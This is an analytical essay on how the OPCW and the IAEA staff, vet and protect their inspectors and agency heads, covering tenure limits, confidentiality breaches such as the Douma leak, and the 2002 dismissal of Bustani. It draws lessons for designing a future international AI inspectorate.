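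## The seven-year limit on OPCW inspectors

Iran deprived the IAEA of some of its most experienced inspectors by refusing to admit them. An agency can also lose experienced inspectors through its own employment rules. The OPCW limits most of its professional staff to seven years of service. In 2023, 35 inspectors, including 21 team leaders, had to leave because of this limit. The OPCW's member states have been adding exceptions to the limit since 2014.

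### Why the OPCW has no permanent careers

The OPCW's members adopted the seven-year limit in a staff regulation in July 1999, about two years after the organisation began work. They call the OPCW a "non-career organisation". The limit covers nearly all professional staff except those in language services, according to *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (Gordon and Ward Neiman, 2023). Support staff in the "general service" grades can stay longer. Gordon and Ward Neiman, ambassadors from New Zealand and Panama, led talks on changing the policy.

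Members have restated the limit in later decisions without giving reasons for it, but its advantages are fairly clear. Newcomers bring recent knowledge from industry, laboratories and armed forces. Regular vacancies give every country repeated chances to place its citizens. Officials who have to leave also find it harder to turn a department into a personal domain. Members still care about the vacancies. In 2023 some opposed rehiring former staff because they feared it would further disadvantage under-represented regions.

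The limit's effect on inspectors' independence is harder to judge. Inspectors who cannot stay have little to gain from pleasing the Director-General in their last year or two. But they must then find another job, and many presumably look to the governments or companies that employed them before. An AI inspector near the end of a term might hope to work for a company they inspect.

### Specialities, contracts and training

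Around 2017, the OPCW's secretariat had about 420 staff for some 459 authorised posts, according to IDSA's *Preparing For The 4th Review Conference Of The Chemical Weapons Convention*. Only some of these staff were inspectors.

In 2023 the OPCW advertised for former inspectors willing to return in four specialities: munitions specialists, who know how chemical weapons are built and how to handle explosives; production technologists, who understand chemical plants; analytical chemists, who test samples; and health and safety specialists, who protect the team. The posts were at grade P3, in the middle of the professional scale, and paid about $8,200 a month, depending on family status and the cost of living.

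Candidates needed an advanced degree in a scientific or technical subject and seven years of relevant experience, or a first degree and nine years. People with certified training but no degree could apply with 13 years' experience. For munitions specialists, the OPCW considered experience in fields such as bomb disposal more relevant than a degree. The contract ran for two years, including six months' probation, and total service after rehiring could not exceed three years. Inspections lasted from 48 hours to 48 days and could be in any of the 193 member states.

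Ordinary recruits presumably arrive with similar technical backgrounds, but they still have to learn how to inspect. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that 11 new inspectors completed their initial training in the year to July 2025. Experienced inspectors keep training too. That year, 13 practised reconnaissance and sampling in Slovakia with real chemical warfare agents, and 18 took a course in diplomatic negotiation. Others learned to set up a mobile laboratory or conduct investigative interviews. Some qualifications expire, and two analytical chemists had to recertify to keep their operational status.

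Inspectors may never use some of this training under the procedures the Convention sets out. Since 1997 no member has requested a challenge inspection or a formal investigation of alleged chemical weapons use. Members have instead asked for special missions to Syria and several other countries, and inspectors learn much on those missions that they could not learn in a course.

The seven-year limit makes this experience hard to keep. In July 2025, the OPCW was preparing for more chemical weapons to be destroyed in Syria, but any inspector serving under the normal rules had joined in July 2018 or later and so had missed the early years of its work there.

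### The departures of 2023

In November 2022, the OPCW's members expected a shortage of experienced inspectors in both 2023 and 2024. They noted in *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2022) that 21 team leaders would reach their tenure limit in 2023. The pandemic had also sharply reduced inspections from 2020 to 2022, so too few new inspectors had gained enough experience for promotion.

Team leaders made up 60% of the 35 inspectors who reached the limit in 2023. OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024) records that junior inspectors had had fewer opportunities than usual to gain operational experience. Because the limit is fixed, an inspector who was largely unable to travel for three of the seven years still had to leave at the end of the term, with far less fieldwork than a predecessor.

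The departures probably coincided because the OPCW had hired many of these people around 2016. If it filled all their posts in a single year, it could expect another wave of departures in about 2030.

It is much less clear how far the losses harmed inspections. The Director-General reported in 2025 that the limit made it hard to maintain the right mix of technical specialities and affected training, planning and the passing on of knowledge. The complaints are plausible, but they came from an office that had been seeking more freedom over staffing. Neither the report nor the members' decisions identify an inspection that failed because the team lacked experience.

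### Exceptions to the limit

The members first relaxed the limit for inspectors in December 2014, when their annual conference let the Director-General rehire former ones for up to three years. OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2014) set three conditions. Rehired inspectors must have been away for at least a full year, the Director-General could choose them only if no other qualified candidate with relevant experience was available, and they could make up no more than 20% of inspectors. The conference described the measure as exceptional and renewed it in 2017, 2019, 2022 and 2024.

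The conditions for rehiring inspectors loosened slightly over time. By 2022 former inspectors needed only a break of unspecified length before returning. In 2024 the members changed the 20% limit on rehired inspectors from a share of serving inspectors to a share of authorised posts, which allows more rehiring when posts are vacant. With 100 posts and 80 serving inspectors, the old wording would allow 16 rehired inspectors and the new wording 20.

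The scheme is meant to pass on knowledge as well as fill gaps. The 2023 advertisement required at least six years' experience as an inspector and made training newcomers part of the job. But it offered P3 posts, whose holders would lead a team only in exceptional circumstances. These hires would not directly replace the 21 team leaders, although the scheme also allows the OPCW to rehire former team leaders to that role.

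Changing the limit for other staff was harder. Gordon and Ward Neiman held five meetings in the autumn of 2023, after earlier talks on much the same ideas. The great majority of delegations supported modest changes. Most could accept short extensions for a few current staff, but the delegations could not agree on rehiring people who had left, so the ambassadors dropped rehiring from their draft.

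The conference adopted the extensions that November. OPCW (2023) limits them to one year at a time, three years in total and ten posts at once, and requires recipients to have an excellent record. A year later, a paper circulated at the request of New Zealand and Mexico raised the idea of rehiring again. The conference referred the question to the Executive Council, which agreed in March 2025 that former staff could compete for a second seven-year term in posts that the Director-General chooses.

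| Exception | Who can use it | Extra time allowed | Maximum number at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehiring of inspectors, from 2014 | Former inspectors, after a break | Up to 3 years | 20% of authorised inspector posts since 2024 |
| Extensions, from 2023 | Staff reaching the seven-year limit | 1 year at a time, up to 3 years | 10 posts |
| Second terms, from 2025 | Former staff, normally after at least 3 years away | 7 years, once only | 20 posts |

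Under the 2025 rule, the OPCW can employ someone for a total of 14 years, although not continuously. Extensions and second terms together can cover at most 30 posts, about 7% of the roughly 420 staff the organisation had around 2017. Most professional staff still have to leave after seven years.

If the limit allows exceptions, an inspector who hopes for an extension has a reason to please the Director-General, who decides whether to grant it. A government with influence over the Director-General could then affect the inspector's career without contacting the inspector. A fixed limit avoids this risk. Publishing the criteria for extensions and having a panel decide would reduce it, though a panel would take longer to fill urgent gaps.

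The conference was due to review the rehiring of inspectors in 2026, the year the three-year trial of extensions ended, and the Council is due to review the second terms in 2027. In 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget, largely because of unpaid American contributions (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). A shortage of money strengthens the case for rehiring people who need little training, but leaves fewer posts for newcomers.

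Between December 2014 and March 2025, the members made seven decisions to create or renew these exceptions. The founders of an AI inspectorate could avoid much of this negotiation by allowing a fixed share of longer appointments from the start. States would probably find it easier to agree on that share before they knew which of their citizens would benefit.

### The IAEA's more flexible approach

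Gordon and Ward Neiman describe the IAEA and the body that monitors nuclear tests as "similar non-career" organisations, so the IAEA is not an example of an inspectorate built on lifelong careers. Delegations and OPCW staff compared the OPCW with both in the 2023 talks. The OPCW's members then noted that comparable organisations applied their tenure policies more flexibly while remaining non-career.

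This flexibility may help explain why the IAEA had such experienced inspectors for Iran to exclude. A strict seven-year limit might already have removed some of them. However, the IAEA also covered a different subject, had a larger task in Iran and used its own recruitment methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the two policies.

### Recent knowledge and inspection experience

An AI inspectorate would have a stronger reason than the OPCW to keep hiring new people. If AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate, a seven-year term would cover three to fourteen cycles. The skills of an inspector hired to read training code could be badly out of date well before the term ended.

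Other skills the job requires would go out of date more slowly. An inspector has to learn how to question an engineer whose employer has prepared the answers, and how to notice when a company has rearranged its records before a visit. It also helps to remember what a data centre looked like two years earlier and which explanation its managers gave then. Tim McCarthy found in Iraq that such knowledge takes several visits to build. Rapid turnover would keep removing inspectors just as they had acquired it.

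A limit on years served is a crude way to keep inspectors' knowledge current, because it also removes people who have kept up. The OPCW's recertification requirements are a more direct way. An AI inspectorate could test its code specialists every year and give them several months at a time for outside research. Universities would be safer hosts than AI companies, because an inspector who had worked for a company could not easily inspect it afterwards. But universities might lack the large clusters that inspectors most need to understand.

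Suppose an inspectorate hires people with no experience of inspection, takes on the same number each year and loses them only when their terms end. The average inspector is then halfway through a term, so average experience is 3.5 years under a seven-year cap and 1.5 years under a three-year rotation.

Now suppose the inspectorate keeps 30 people for 20-year careers and replaces the other 70 every three years. The permanent inspectors average ten years' experience and the others 1.5, so the overall average is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1.5 = 4.05 years.

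| Staffing rule for 100 inspectors | Average experience | New inspectors each year | Inspectors with at least 5 years' experience | Inspectors who joined in the past 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-year cap | 3.5 years | 14 | 29 | 43 |
| Three-year rotation | 1.5 years | 33 | None | 100 |
| 30 permanent, 70 on three-year terms | 4.1 years | 25 | 23 | 75 |

The mixed system has the highest average experience and far more recent recruits than the seven-year cap. It could send out 30 teams of three, each with a permanent inspector in charge and two people who had recently worked elsewhere. Its main disadvantages are that it must recruit and train 25 people a year instead of 14, and that most of its inspectors are always fairly new. The seven-year cap spreads experience more evenly and has slightly more people with at least five years in the job.

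The result depends heavily on whether permanent staff stay. If they left after ten years, the mixed system's average would fall to 2.55 years, well below the average under the seven-year cap. They would have to stay for a little over 16 years for the two averages to match. That seems unlikely for machine-learning researchers, whom companies are eager to hire, but more plausible for interviewers, auditors and some data-centre engineers. Permanent posts would therefore suit team leaders drawn from these last three groups, with three-year terms for most of the people who read training code.

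The permanent posts would also reopen the argument about geographical balance, because only one or two of the 30 would become vacant each year. A country that joined the agreement late might wait many years for a realistic chance at one. The inspectorate could leave some of these posts empty at first, but its experienced core would later be smaller.

These averages would not apply when the inspectorate opened. If it hired all 100 people at once under a seven-year cap, their average experience would rise to seven years and then fall to zero when they all left. The OPCW's losses in 2023 were a much milder version of this problem. The founders could avoid it by giving equal numbers of the first recruits terms of four, five, six, seven, eight, nine and ten years, and giving every replacement seven years. About 14 people would then leave every year from the fourth year onwards. The longest terms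 should probably go to the likely team leaders, who would have to train most of the replacements.

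## Vetting inspectors and protecting company secrets

Inspectors who leave an inspectorate take some knowledge of the sites they inspected. The OPCW has had to plan for this from the start because its inspectors enter private chemical plants, whose owners may have spent years developing a process that competitors would like to copy. AI companies would have the same worry about inspectors in their laboratories.

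### The OPCW's confidentiality rules

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, usually called the Confidentiality Annex, sets the OPCW's basic rules. It requires the OPCW to ask only for the information it needs. Information is confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the Director-General judges that releasing it could damage that state or the working of the Convention. The OPCW (2017) policy on confidentiality adds more detailed rules and sets three classification levels.

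| Level | Harm that disclosure could do | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to a state, a company or the Convention | General reports on inspections, routine confidential letters |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection plans and reports, unpublished details of production processes |
| Highly Protected | Serious damage | Samples and their analysis, site photographs, process diagrams, customer lists |

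A document's classification level determines how staff must handle it. Whatever the level, staff may read only what their duties require, however senior they are. The OPCW must authorise access to Highly Protected material in writing, case by case, and a second, senior official must normally approve any copy. The OPCW records who has seen each confidential item and when. It must give a state at least 30 days' notice before an employee gains access to confidential information about activities on that state's territory.

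During an inspection, the most sensitive documents can stay locked up at the plant, where inspectors read them. Inspectors may not record anything they learn by accident that is unrelated to compliance. The policy treats even clothes and equipment as possible carriers of information, so inspectors may have to change clothes, clean their instruments or, as a last resort, leave an instrument behind. But a state may not use confidentiality to hide a violation. After full consultation, it cannot object if inspectors include a fact they consider relevant in their preliminary findings.

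Every employee signs an individual secrecy agreement that covers their employment and the five years after it. The Annex also forbids staff to disclose confidential information to unauthorised people after they leave, with no time limit. It does not restrict where former inspectors may work.

The OPCW's Director-General must investigate if there is sufficient indication of a confidentiality breach or if a state alleges one. Serving staff face the usual disciplinary measures. Former staff can receive a written censure, a ban on working for the OPCW again, or a loss of financial entitlements. The Director-General can also waive an inspector's immunity so that a national court can try them, but only in serious cases where an individual is clearly responsible and damage has resulted. The policy leaves states to work out whose courts have jurisdiction. An inspector who spied for their own government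 and then returned home would probably never face trial.

If a breach leads to a dispute between a state and the OPCW, a Confidentiality Commission of 20 people, four from each of five regions, handles the dispute. The commission tries mediation first. If that fails, it writes a report with non-binding recommendations. It can make a binding decision only when the dispute is between two states and both agree in advance to be bound.

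A company that lost a secret would be in a weak position under these rules. Only its government could take a case to the commission, so the company would have to persuade it to do so, and under the Annex the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff. AI developers would probably lobby hard for better terms. A compensation fund might reassure some of them, but an inspectorate could hardly afford to cover the theft of a leading company's best model.

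### The leaked Douma assessment

The best-documented breach at the OPCW involved one of its own investigations. In April 2018 dozens of people died in Douma, near Damascus. An OPCW fact-finding team reported in March 2019 that it had reasonable grounds to believe someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. That May, a group that disputed the charges against the Syrian government published an internal OPCW engineering assessment on its website. The assessment argued that two gas cylinders found in Douma had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from the air, which would suggest that rebels had staged the attack.

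The OPCW brought in outside investigators, who interviewed 29 people. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), Ian Henderson, who wrote the assessment, had given university professors a USB drive that he said held only public material. The investigators found Highly Protected documents and images on it. Henderson's earlier job had been to list the Highly Protected information on the cylinders. He had also sent drafts from a personal email account and shown the assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it. A second inspector, Brendan Whelan, had continued to discuss Highly Protected information with OPCW staff after he left in August 2018.

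The investigators could not establish who had passed the assessment to the website. Access records would have helped little, because they track official files, not private documents based on them.

The OPCW censured both men in 2020, and Whelan (2026) writes that it also barred him for life from returning. He appealed to the tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from international bodies. Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them right* (2026), an article highly critical of Whelan, reports that the judges agreed the OPCW had not followed due process. They awarded him €20,000; he had first sought €350,000. According to Whelan, they also ordered the OPCW to reverse the sanction. The OPCW had called the breaches serious, but its published report does not mention waiving either man's immunity.

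The tribunal did not rule on what happened in Douma. Whelan maintains that the final report left out the opinion of German toxicologists who had ruled out chlorine as the cause of more than 40 deaths. He wrote to the Director-General, Fernando Arias, who replied by reminding him of his secrecy agreement. The OPCW says Whelan had approved the interim report in writing and had not seen the large amount of evidence the team obtained after he left. In 2023 another OPCW investigation concluded that at least one Syrian military helicopter had carried out the attack, which makes Henderson's theory hard to defend.

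Need-to-know rules may have made this dispute worse. By the OPCW's account, both men had seen only part of the evidence, and keeping the rest from them made it harder to change their minds. An AI inspectorate could let an inspector who disputes a finding read the whole file and attach a confidential dissent. More people would then see sensitive material, but a dissenter would have less reason to go to outsiders.

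### What vetting can find

Henderson and Whelan would both have looked like safe appointments. In their first spells at the OPCW, Henderson had served about eight years and Whelan about thirteen. Both had become team leaders and had been rehired after several years away. Vetting, which checks a person's background, loyalties and finances, could hardly have predicted that they would reject a report's conclusions.

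An international body is also poorly equipped to find ordinary spies, because it has no police or intelligence service. It can check degrees, call former employers and ask candidates to declare their investments, debts, relatives and other work, but a competent intelligence service would send someone with a genuine career and good references. The OPCW (2017) staff rules cover loyalty, outside interests and the information employees must supply. Declarations are useful mainly because a false one can justify dismissal later.

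The organisation has to ask governments about a candidate's criminal record or contacts with intelligence services. The candidate's own government usually knows the most, but it is also the most likely to have recruited the candidate as a spy. UNSCOM's experience with borrowed experts suggests that asking governments to vouch for their own citizens offers little protection.

The state awaiting inspection has a stronger motive to look for spies. It can check a proposed inspector's name against its intelligence files and object. But it may invent a suspicion to keep out a good inspector, and the organisation cannot judge the objection if the evidence is secret. An AI inspectorate could ask the state to show its evidence to a small panel of vetted judges from other countries, though intelligence services would often refuse.

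Stricter screening would also turn away honest applicants. Suppose 200 people apply and two are spies. If screening catches half the spies and wrongly rejects 5% of everyone else, it rejects one spy and about ten honest applicants, and the other spy gets through. Those rejections would matter most if they included any of the few applicants who can read training code. The inspectorate would also have to repeat the checks, because a government can recruit an inspector years after they are appointed.

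### The Russian operation of 2018

A government can also steal an inspectorate's secrets without placing anyone on its staff. In April 2018 four Russian intelligence officers tried to break into the OPCW's wifi from a car park beside its headquarters, as Al-Bab recounts. They had entered the Netherlands on diplomatic passports and had interception equipment in the boot of a hired car. Dutch officers stopped them on 13 April and expelled them. The Dutch defence ministry made the operation public that October, while Russia called the trip routine. The ministry said the men worked for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and had also planned to travel to Spiez in Switzerland, where a laboratory analysed samples for the OPCW.

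At the time, the OPCW was dealing with Douma and the poisoning in England of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter. The day after the Dutch stopped the four men, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, read publicly from a confidential laboratory report on the Skripal case. The report mentioned traces of BZ, an incapacitating chemical, and Lavrov suggested that the poison was BZ rather than the nerve agent Novichok. A few days later, the OPCW explained that the BZ came from a control sample it had used to check the laboratories' work. However Russia got the report, the OPCW had to reveal part of its testing procedure to correct Lavrov's misleading use of it.

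The headquarters of an AI inspectorate would be a more valuable target. It might hold registers of every member's large computing clusters, and a hacker could copy all the registers, whereas a planted inspector would see only a few sites at a time. The inspectorate would also depend on its host country to catch intruders, as the OPCW depended on the Dutch. The host would therefore need a capable counterintelligence service that neither the United States nor China suspected of helping the other, and few countries would have one. Leaving the most sensitive records at the inspected sites, as the OPCW often does, would give intruders less to steal.

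### What AI inspectors could take away

A thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it, while one who steals a diagram of a chemical process still has to build the plant. A model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Sending it would take a little over two hours at one gigabit per second and more than nine days at ten megabits per second. So a company can make theft over the network much harder by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights.

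This would not protect the ideas behind the model, because an inspector who understands a new training method might be able to describe it from memory in a few sentences.

| What an inspector might take | Rough size | How it could leave | Most useful protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A terabyte | Portable drive or network | No personal devices, limits on outgoing data |
| Training code | Megabytes | Small drive, email or photographs | Read-only terminals, a second inspector present |
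| A training method | A few sentences | Memory | Fewer people with access, limits on later jobs |

Inspectors should rarely need to hold a model's weights. To confirm that a company has released the same model it tested, they can compare cryptographic hashes, which are short numbers calculated from all the weights. Changing even one weight almost certainly produces a different hash. The inspectors would still need to check that the computer calculated the hash correctly from the weights actually in service. They could do this on a machine that both they and the company had examined, without taking the weights away.

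An American case shows how hard it is to stop insiders from taking smaller files. Starting in 2022, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than a thousand confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account. According to prosecutors, he copied text into a note-taking program on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDFs, which helped him avoid detection. He was working with two Chinese technology companies at the time. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

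Google had far more control over Ding than it would have over an international inspector. It owned his laptop and the network he used, and he lived in the country that prosecuted him. Even so, the verdict came more than three years after the first uploads, by which time much of the technical information was probably out of date. The threat of prosecution might deter some inspectors, but a conviction could not restore a company's lead.

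### What protection costs in inspection quality

Read-only terminals at the inspected site would let inspectors examine code without copying it. The main danger is that a company that supplied the terminal could show them altered files. The inspectorate could avoid this by using its own terminal, letting the host examine it, and storing it on site under a double lock, as was done with equipment under the INF Treaty. Inspectors would still work more slowly than at headquarters, where they could use all their own software and ask colleagues for help. They would also find it harder to notice suspiciously similar explanations from two companies, because they could not compare the files side by side.

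A ban on taking devices or copies away would protect weights and code well but weaken the evidence. If a government denied a violation, the inspectorate might have only its inspectors' word for what they had seen. To address this, the inspectorate could leave a copy of the disputed files at the site in a container sealed by both sides. The host could break the seal and destroy the copy, but other governments would then know it had done so.

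Working in pairs makes it harder for one inspector to photograph a screen or plug in a drive unnoticed. The two should have different nationalities, so that they are less likely to work for the same government. Pairing would halve the number of sites where scarce specialists could work at once. The invented inspectorate, with 20 people able to read training code, could send them to ten sites instead of 20. Pairing also cannot stop inspectors from remembering what they read.

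Restricting inspectors' later employment is the most direct way to protect the methods they remember. AI changes so quickly that much of what an inspector knew would be out of date after a one- or two-year ban on joining a competitor. The inspectorate would probably have to pay people while they waited. At the OPCW's 2023 rate of about $8,200 a month, paying each leaver for a year would cost about $1.4 million annually if 14 people left each year, as under a seven-year cap, or $3.2 million if 33 left, as under a three-year rotation. AI researchers would expect higher pay. Recruitment would be a bigger problem, because a researcher who served for three years and then waited for two would have been away from frontier work for five. The ban would also be hard to enforce if a former inspector's own government wanted to employ them.

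The inspectorate could also separate the people who see raw data from those who write conclusions. A few specialists would read the training code and answer questions set in advance, such as whether it contained a method that the agreement banned. Other staff would combine the answers with chip counts, power records and interviews to write the conclusions. Few people would then know any company's methods, which would make a leak easier to trace. But the writers could not check the specialists' reading of the code, and the specialists might miss something whose importance was clear only from the power records. Like Henderson, the specialists could also be convinced by the part of the evidence they had seen.

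The inspectorate could reduce this risk by having a second pair of specialists reread a random sample of the code, and by letting the first pair comment on the draft conclusions. Both measures would take more time from specialists, who are the hardest people to recruit. The inspectorate could reasonably reserve the full protections for training code and methods, which an inspector with a good memory can steal, and use lighter rules for counting chips, where an inspector learns much less that is useful to a competitor.

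## The dismissal of José Bustani and the independence of agency heads

The OPCW's Director-General has power over every inspector's career, so a government that could remove the Director-General at will could influence the whole staff. In April 2002 the United States persuaded the OPCW's members to dismiss their first Director-General, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, three years before his term was due to end. Governments also pressured Butler at UNSCOM and Blix at UNMOVIC, but neither lost his post mid-term.

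### From re-election to dismissal

Bustani began a four-year term in May 1997. In May 2000, a year before it ended, the members reappointed him by acclamation for a second term lasting until May 2005. The United States supported the renewal, according to *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002). The OPCW later claimed that some members had already doubted his management and had accepted him only because there was no other candidate.

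Hansard (2002) records that in February 2001 the British ambassador and representatives of other large contributors complained to Bustani about deep cuts to inspections. In April a similar group pressed him about financial controls and his next budget. Both visits took place before his second term began, so if members had waited until that spring to vote on his renewal, the dissatisfied ones could have lawfully opposed it.

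The American campaign to remove Bustani began in late January 2002. The United States, together with Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea, first asked Brazil to arrange his departure. When that failed, it asked him to resign, and in March it put a no-confidence motion to the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council. The motion needed the support of two-thirds of all members, or 28 votes, but received only 17, with five against and 18 abstentions.

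The United States then turned to the full membership, and a third of the members agreed to hold a special session. The OPCW's legal adviser had already concluded that the Chemical Weapons Convention had no provision for ending a Director-General's term early, according to OPCW's *Note by the Director-General Forwarding the Legal Adviser's Opinion* (2002).

On 22 April the session dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session of the Conference* (2002) lists Britain, Germany, Japan and India among the supporters. Belarus, Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran, Mexico and Russia voted against, and France abstained. Dismissal required two-thirds of members "present and voting", which excluded abstentions. The 48 votes were therefore 87% of the votes counted, although they came from only a third of the OPCW's 145 members.

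### Mismanagement or Iraq

The US ambassador, Donald Mahley, accused Bustani of running a deficit, destroying staff morale and treating the Executive Council with disdain, according to the Acronym Institute's *Statements to CWC Special Session, April 21*. A US official told Brugger that the last straw was Bustani's attempt to remove his Australian deputy, John Gee. Mahley also read out a private message attributed to Bustani, dated 5 April, which offered to give the deputy's post to an American "freely chosen by the United States" if that would make the session unnecessary. If the message was genuine, Bustani was willing to give up some of the independence he was defending in public.

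Bustani said Washington objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the Convention, which would have opened the country to OPCW inspectors. In the Guardian, the journalist George Monbiot argued that removing him would help make war the only way of dealing with Iraq's chemical weapons. A State Department official called Bustani's claim "silly", according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002). Bustani gave other reasons in OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002): he had insisted on equal access for inspectors in every country and had refused one member's demand for copies of every inspection report.

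There is evidence for both accounts. Several governments had complained about the OPCW's finances in 2001, so Washington did not invent the mismanagement charge a year later. But the members had approved a tight budget, and Bustani said that the external auditor had just cleared the 2001 accounts. Iraq was also a real grievance. In its list of charges, the United States complained that he had offered OPCW inspectors to the UN bodies dealing with Iraq. It treated this as overreach, however, and the charge does not show that it removed him to clear the way for an invasion. Trevor Findlay, who ran the verification research centre VERTIC in London, thought the American campaign "ham fisted" but agreed that the OPCW's management left a lot to be desired.

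The members' resolution cited only a "lack of confidence" in Bustani, so governments with different motives could vote for it without deciding which account was right. Bustani said that he had offered to submit to an independent inquiry and that his critics had refused.

### The threat to withhold money

The United States paid 22% of the OPCW's budget. An OPCW official told Brugger that the United States had implicitly threatened not to pay the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed. Bustani said the American contribution that year was €12 million and half had already been paid, which left €6 million, or about 11% of the annual budget, at risk. He asked the delegates whether that was too high a price for the organisation's independence. The OPCW was already so short of money that it was carrying out only 55% of its planned inspections.

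No one can say how many votes the threat changed. The British government told Parliament that it had voted for dismissal because Bustani had lost the confidence of much of the Executive Council. But after the vote, a US official indicated that Washington would speed up payment of its arrears, which makes the link between the money and the dismissal more plausible. Brazilian newspapers alleged that the United States had also agreed to pay other countries' dues in return for their support, but the State Department denied this.

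### A judgment that came too late

Bustani took his case to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal in July 2002. The OPCW replied that the tribunal had no jurisdiction, because a Director-General was not a staff member and the decision was political. In *Judgment No. 2232*, the tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that Bustani was an international civil servant, and that ending such a person's appointment early is an administrative decision even when the reasons are political.

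The judges accepted that the members had called the special session correctly, but found their reasons "extremely vague". They reasoned that a fixed term could not protect the head of an organisation if the members could end it whenever they liked, and that officials would then be "vulnerable to pressures and to political change". The judges thought that grave misconduct might justify dismissal in exceptional cases, but only after the accused had put a defence to an independent and impartial body, and Bustani had received no such hearing.

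The International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal set aside Bustani's dismissal and awarded him his pay up to May 2005, minus what he had received on leaving, plus €50,000 in moral damages and €5,000 in costs. He had asked for €1 million in moral damages, which he planned to give to the OPCW's assistance programme for developing countries.

The members appointed Rogelio Pfirter to replace Bustani by acclamation on 25 July 2002, six days after Bustani filed his complaint and almost a year before the tribunal delivered its judgment on 16 July 2003. Bustani did not ask for his job back. The judgment was also a weak deterrent to the United States, because the OPCW had to pay and all its members shared the cost. The American share of the moral damages and legal costs, at 22%, would have been about €12,000.

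### Why ElBaradei survived

Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the IAEA since 1997, kept his post despite a similar American campaign. The US administration disliked his positions on Iran's nuclear programme and on the pre-war inspections in Iraq, according to JURIST's *IAEA postpones decision on ElBaradei reappointment after US voices opposition* (2005). *IAEA Leader's Phone Tapped* (Linzer, 2004) reported that the administration had dozens of intercepts of his calls with Iranian diplomats and was searching them for grounds to oust him. Three officials who had read the intercepts said the calls contained no evidence of wrongdoing, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Wiretapping ElBaradei*. Diplomats told Dawn that the wiretapping report had damaged the American campaign.

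The rules made blocking ElBaradei easier than removing Bustani had been. ElBaradei's second term was about to end, and he needed two-thirds of the IAEA's 35-member Board, or 24 votes, to win a third. Twelve opponents could have stopped him, so the United States needed only 11 allies, as Arms Control Today's *ElBaradei Unopposed for Third Term* pointed out. The United States also paid about a quarter of the agency's budget, slightly more than its share at the OPCW. Yet in April 2005 it seemed to be the only Board member against him.

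The main difference between the Bustani and ElBaradei cases was which governments supported the agency head. In 2002 Germany joined the approach to Brazil and voted for Bustani's dismissal, while France abstained. Three years later both backed ElBaradei, as did some developing countries, according to Pomper's *ElBaradei Set to Win Third Term*. By then, post-war searches had found no banned weapons in Iraq, which probably made governments reluctant to punish an inspector for his work there.

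The United States also had no candidate to replace ElBaradei, because Australia's foreign minister, Alexander Downer, had declined to stand as it had hoped. Opponents of a reappointment need a rival candidate, whereas the OPCW could dismiss Bustani first and leave his deputy in charge while it looked for a successor. In June 2005 the United States dropped its opposition, and the Board recommended ElBaradei by consensus. According to a transcript published by the IAEA, ElBaradei told Agence France-Presse that the United States believed heads of agencies should serve only two terms but had joined the consensus because the overwhelming majority of the Board supported him.

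### Dallafior and Grossi

Sabrina Dallafior, a Swiss diplomat, has led the OPCW since 25 July 2026. She was one of eleven candidates. The Executive Council held ten rounds of informal straw polls before agreeing on her, according to the German Permanent Representation to the OPCW (2025), and the full membership appointed her by consensus in November 2025. The Council agreed on her more than nine months before the post became vacant, so even a longer dispute would have left time to find someone. Her term is four years, renewable once, as Bustani's was.

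Rafael Grossi is running for UN secretary-general while still heading the IAEA. To win, a candidate needs nine of the Security Council's 15 votes and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France. In October, *Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support* (Lederer, 2026) counted Grossi among the three leading candidates, although two permanent members opposed him. In the tenth straw poll, on 30 November, he had seven votes for and eight against, with three permanent members opposed. The Council had still not chosen anyone by 4 December (ABC News, *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general*, 2026), and the new term is due to begin on 1 January.

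A candidacy like Grossi's creates a conflict of interest. The IAEA's head reports on Iran, whose nuclear sites the United States has bombed, while running for UN Secretary-General, a post for which the United States can veto him. Even if he reports exactly what his inspectors find, Iran can accuse him of slanting his reports to win votes. The conflict would be worse at an AI inspectorate, because the United States and China would be the main countries under inspection and either could veto the inspectorate's head if he or she ran for Secretary-General.

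However, running a technical agency through several wars is relevant experience for a secretary-general, and a rule against candidates like Grossi would shrink the field. If he had stepped down to campaign, the IAEA would have lost its leader while it was trying to regain access to Iran's damaged sites. Agency staff also prepare the reports, which the Board can question. Opposition from three permanent members might suggest that Grossi has not tailored his work to please them, but this is weak evidence because the ballots are secret and a report that pleases one power may annoy another.

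### Four rules tested against the cases

A single long term would spare an agency head from campaigning for reappointment. Under a seven-year term, though, Bustani would still have had two years left when the United States moved against him. ElBaradei would have had to leave in late 2004, giving Washington the departure it wanted despite his wide support. Members would also lose a lawful way to replace a poor head after four years, so they may be more tempted to force one out. A single long term would therefore work only with strong protection against dismissal.

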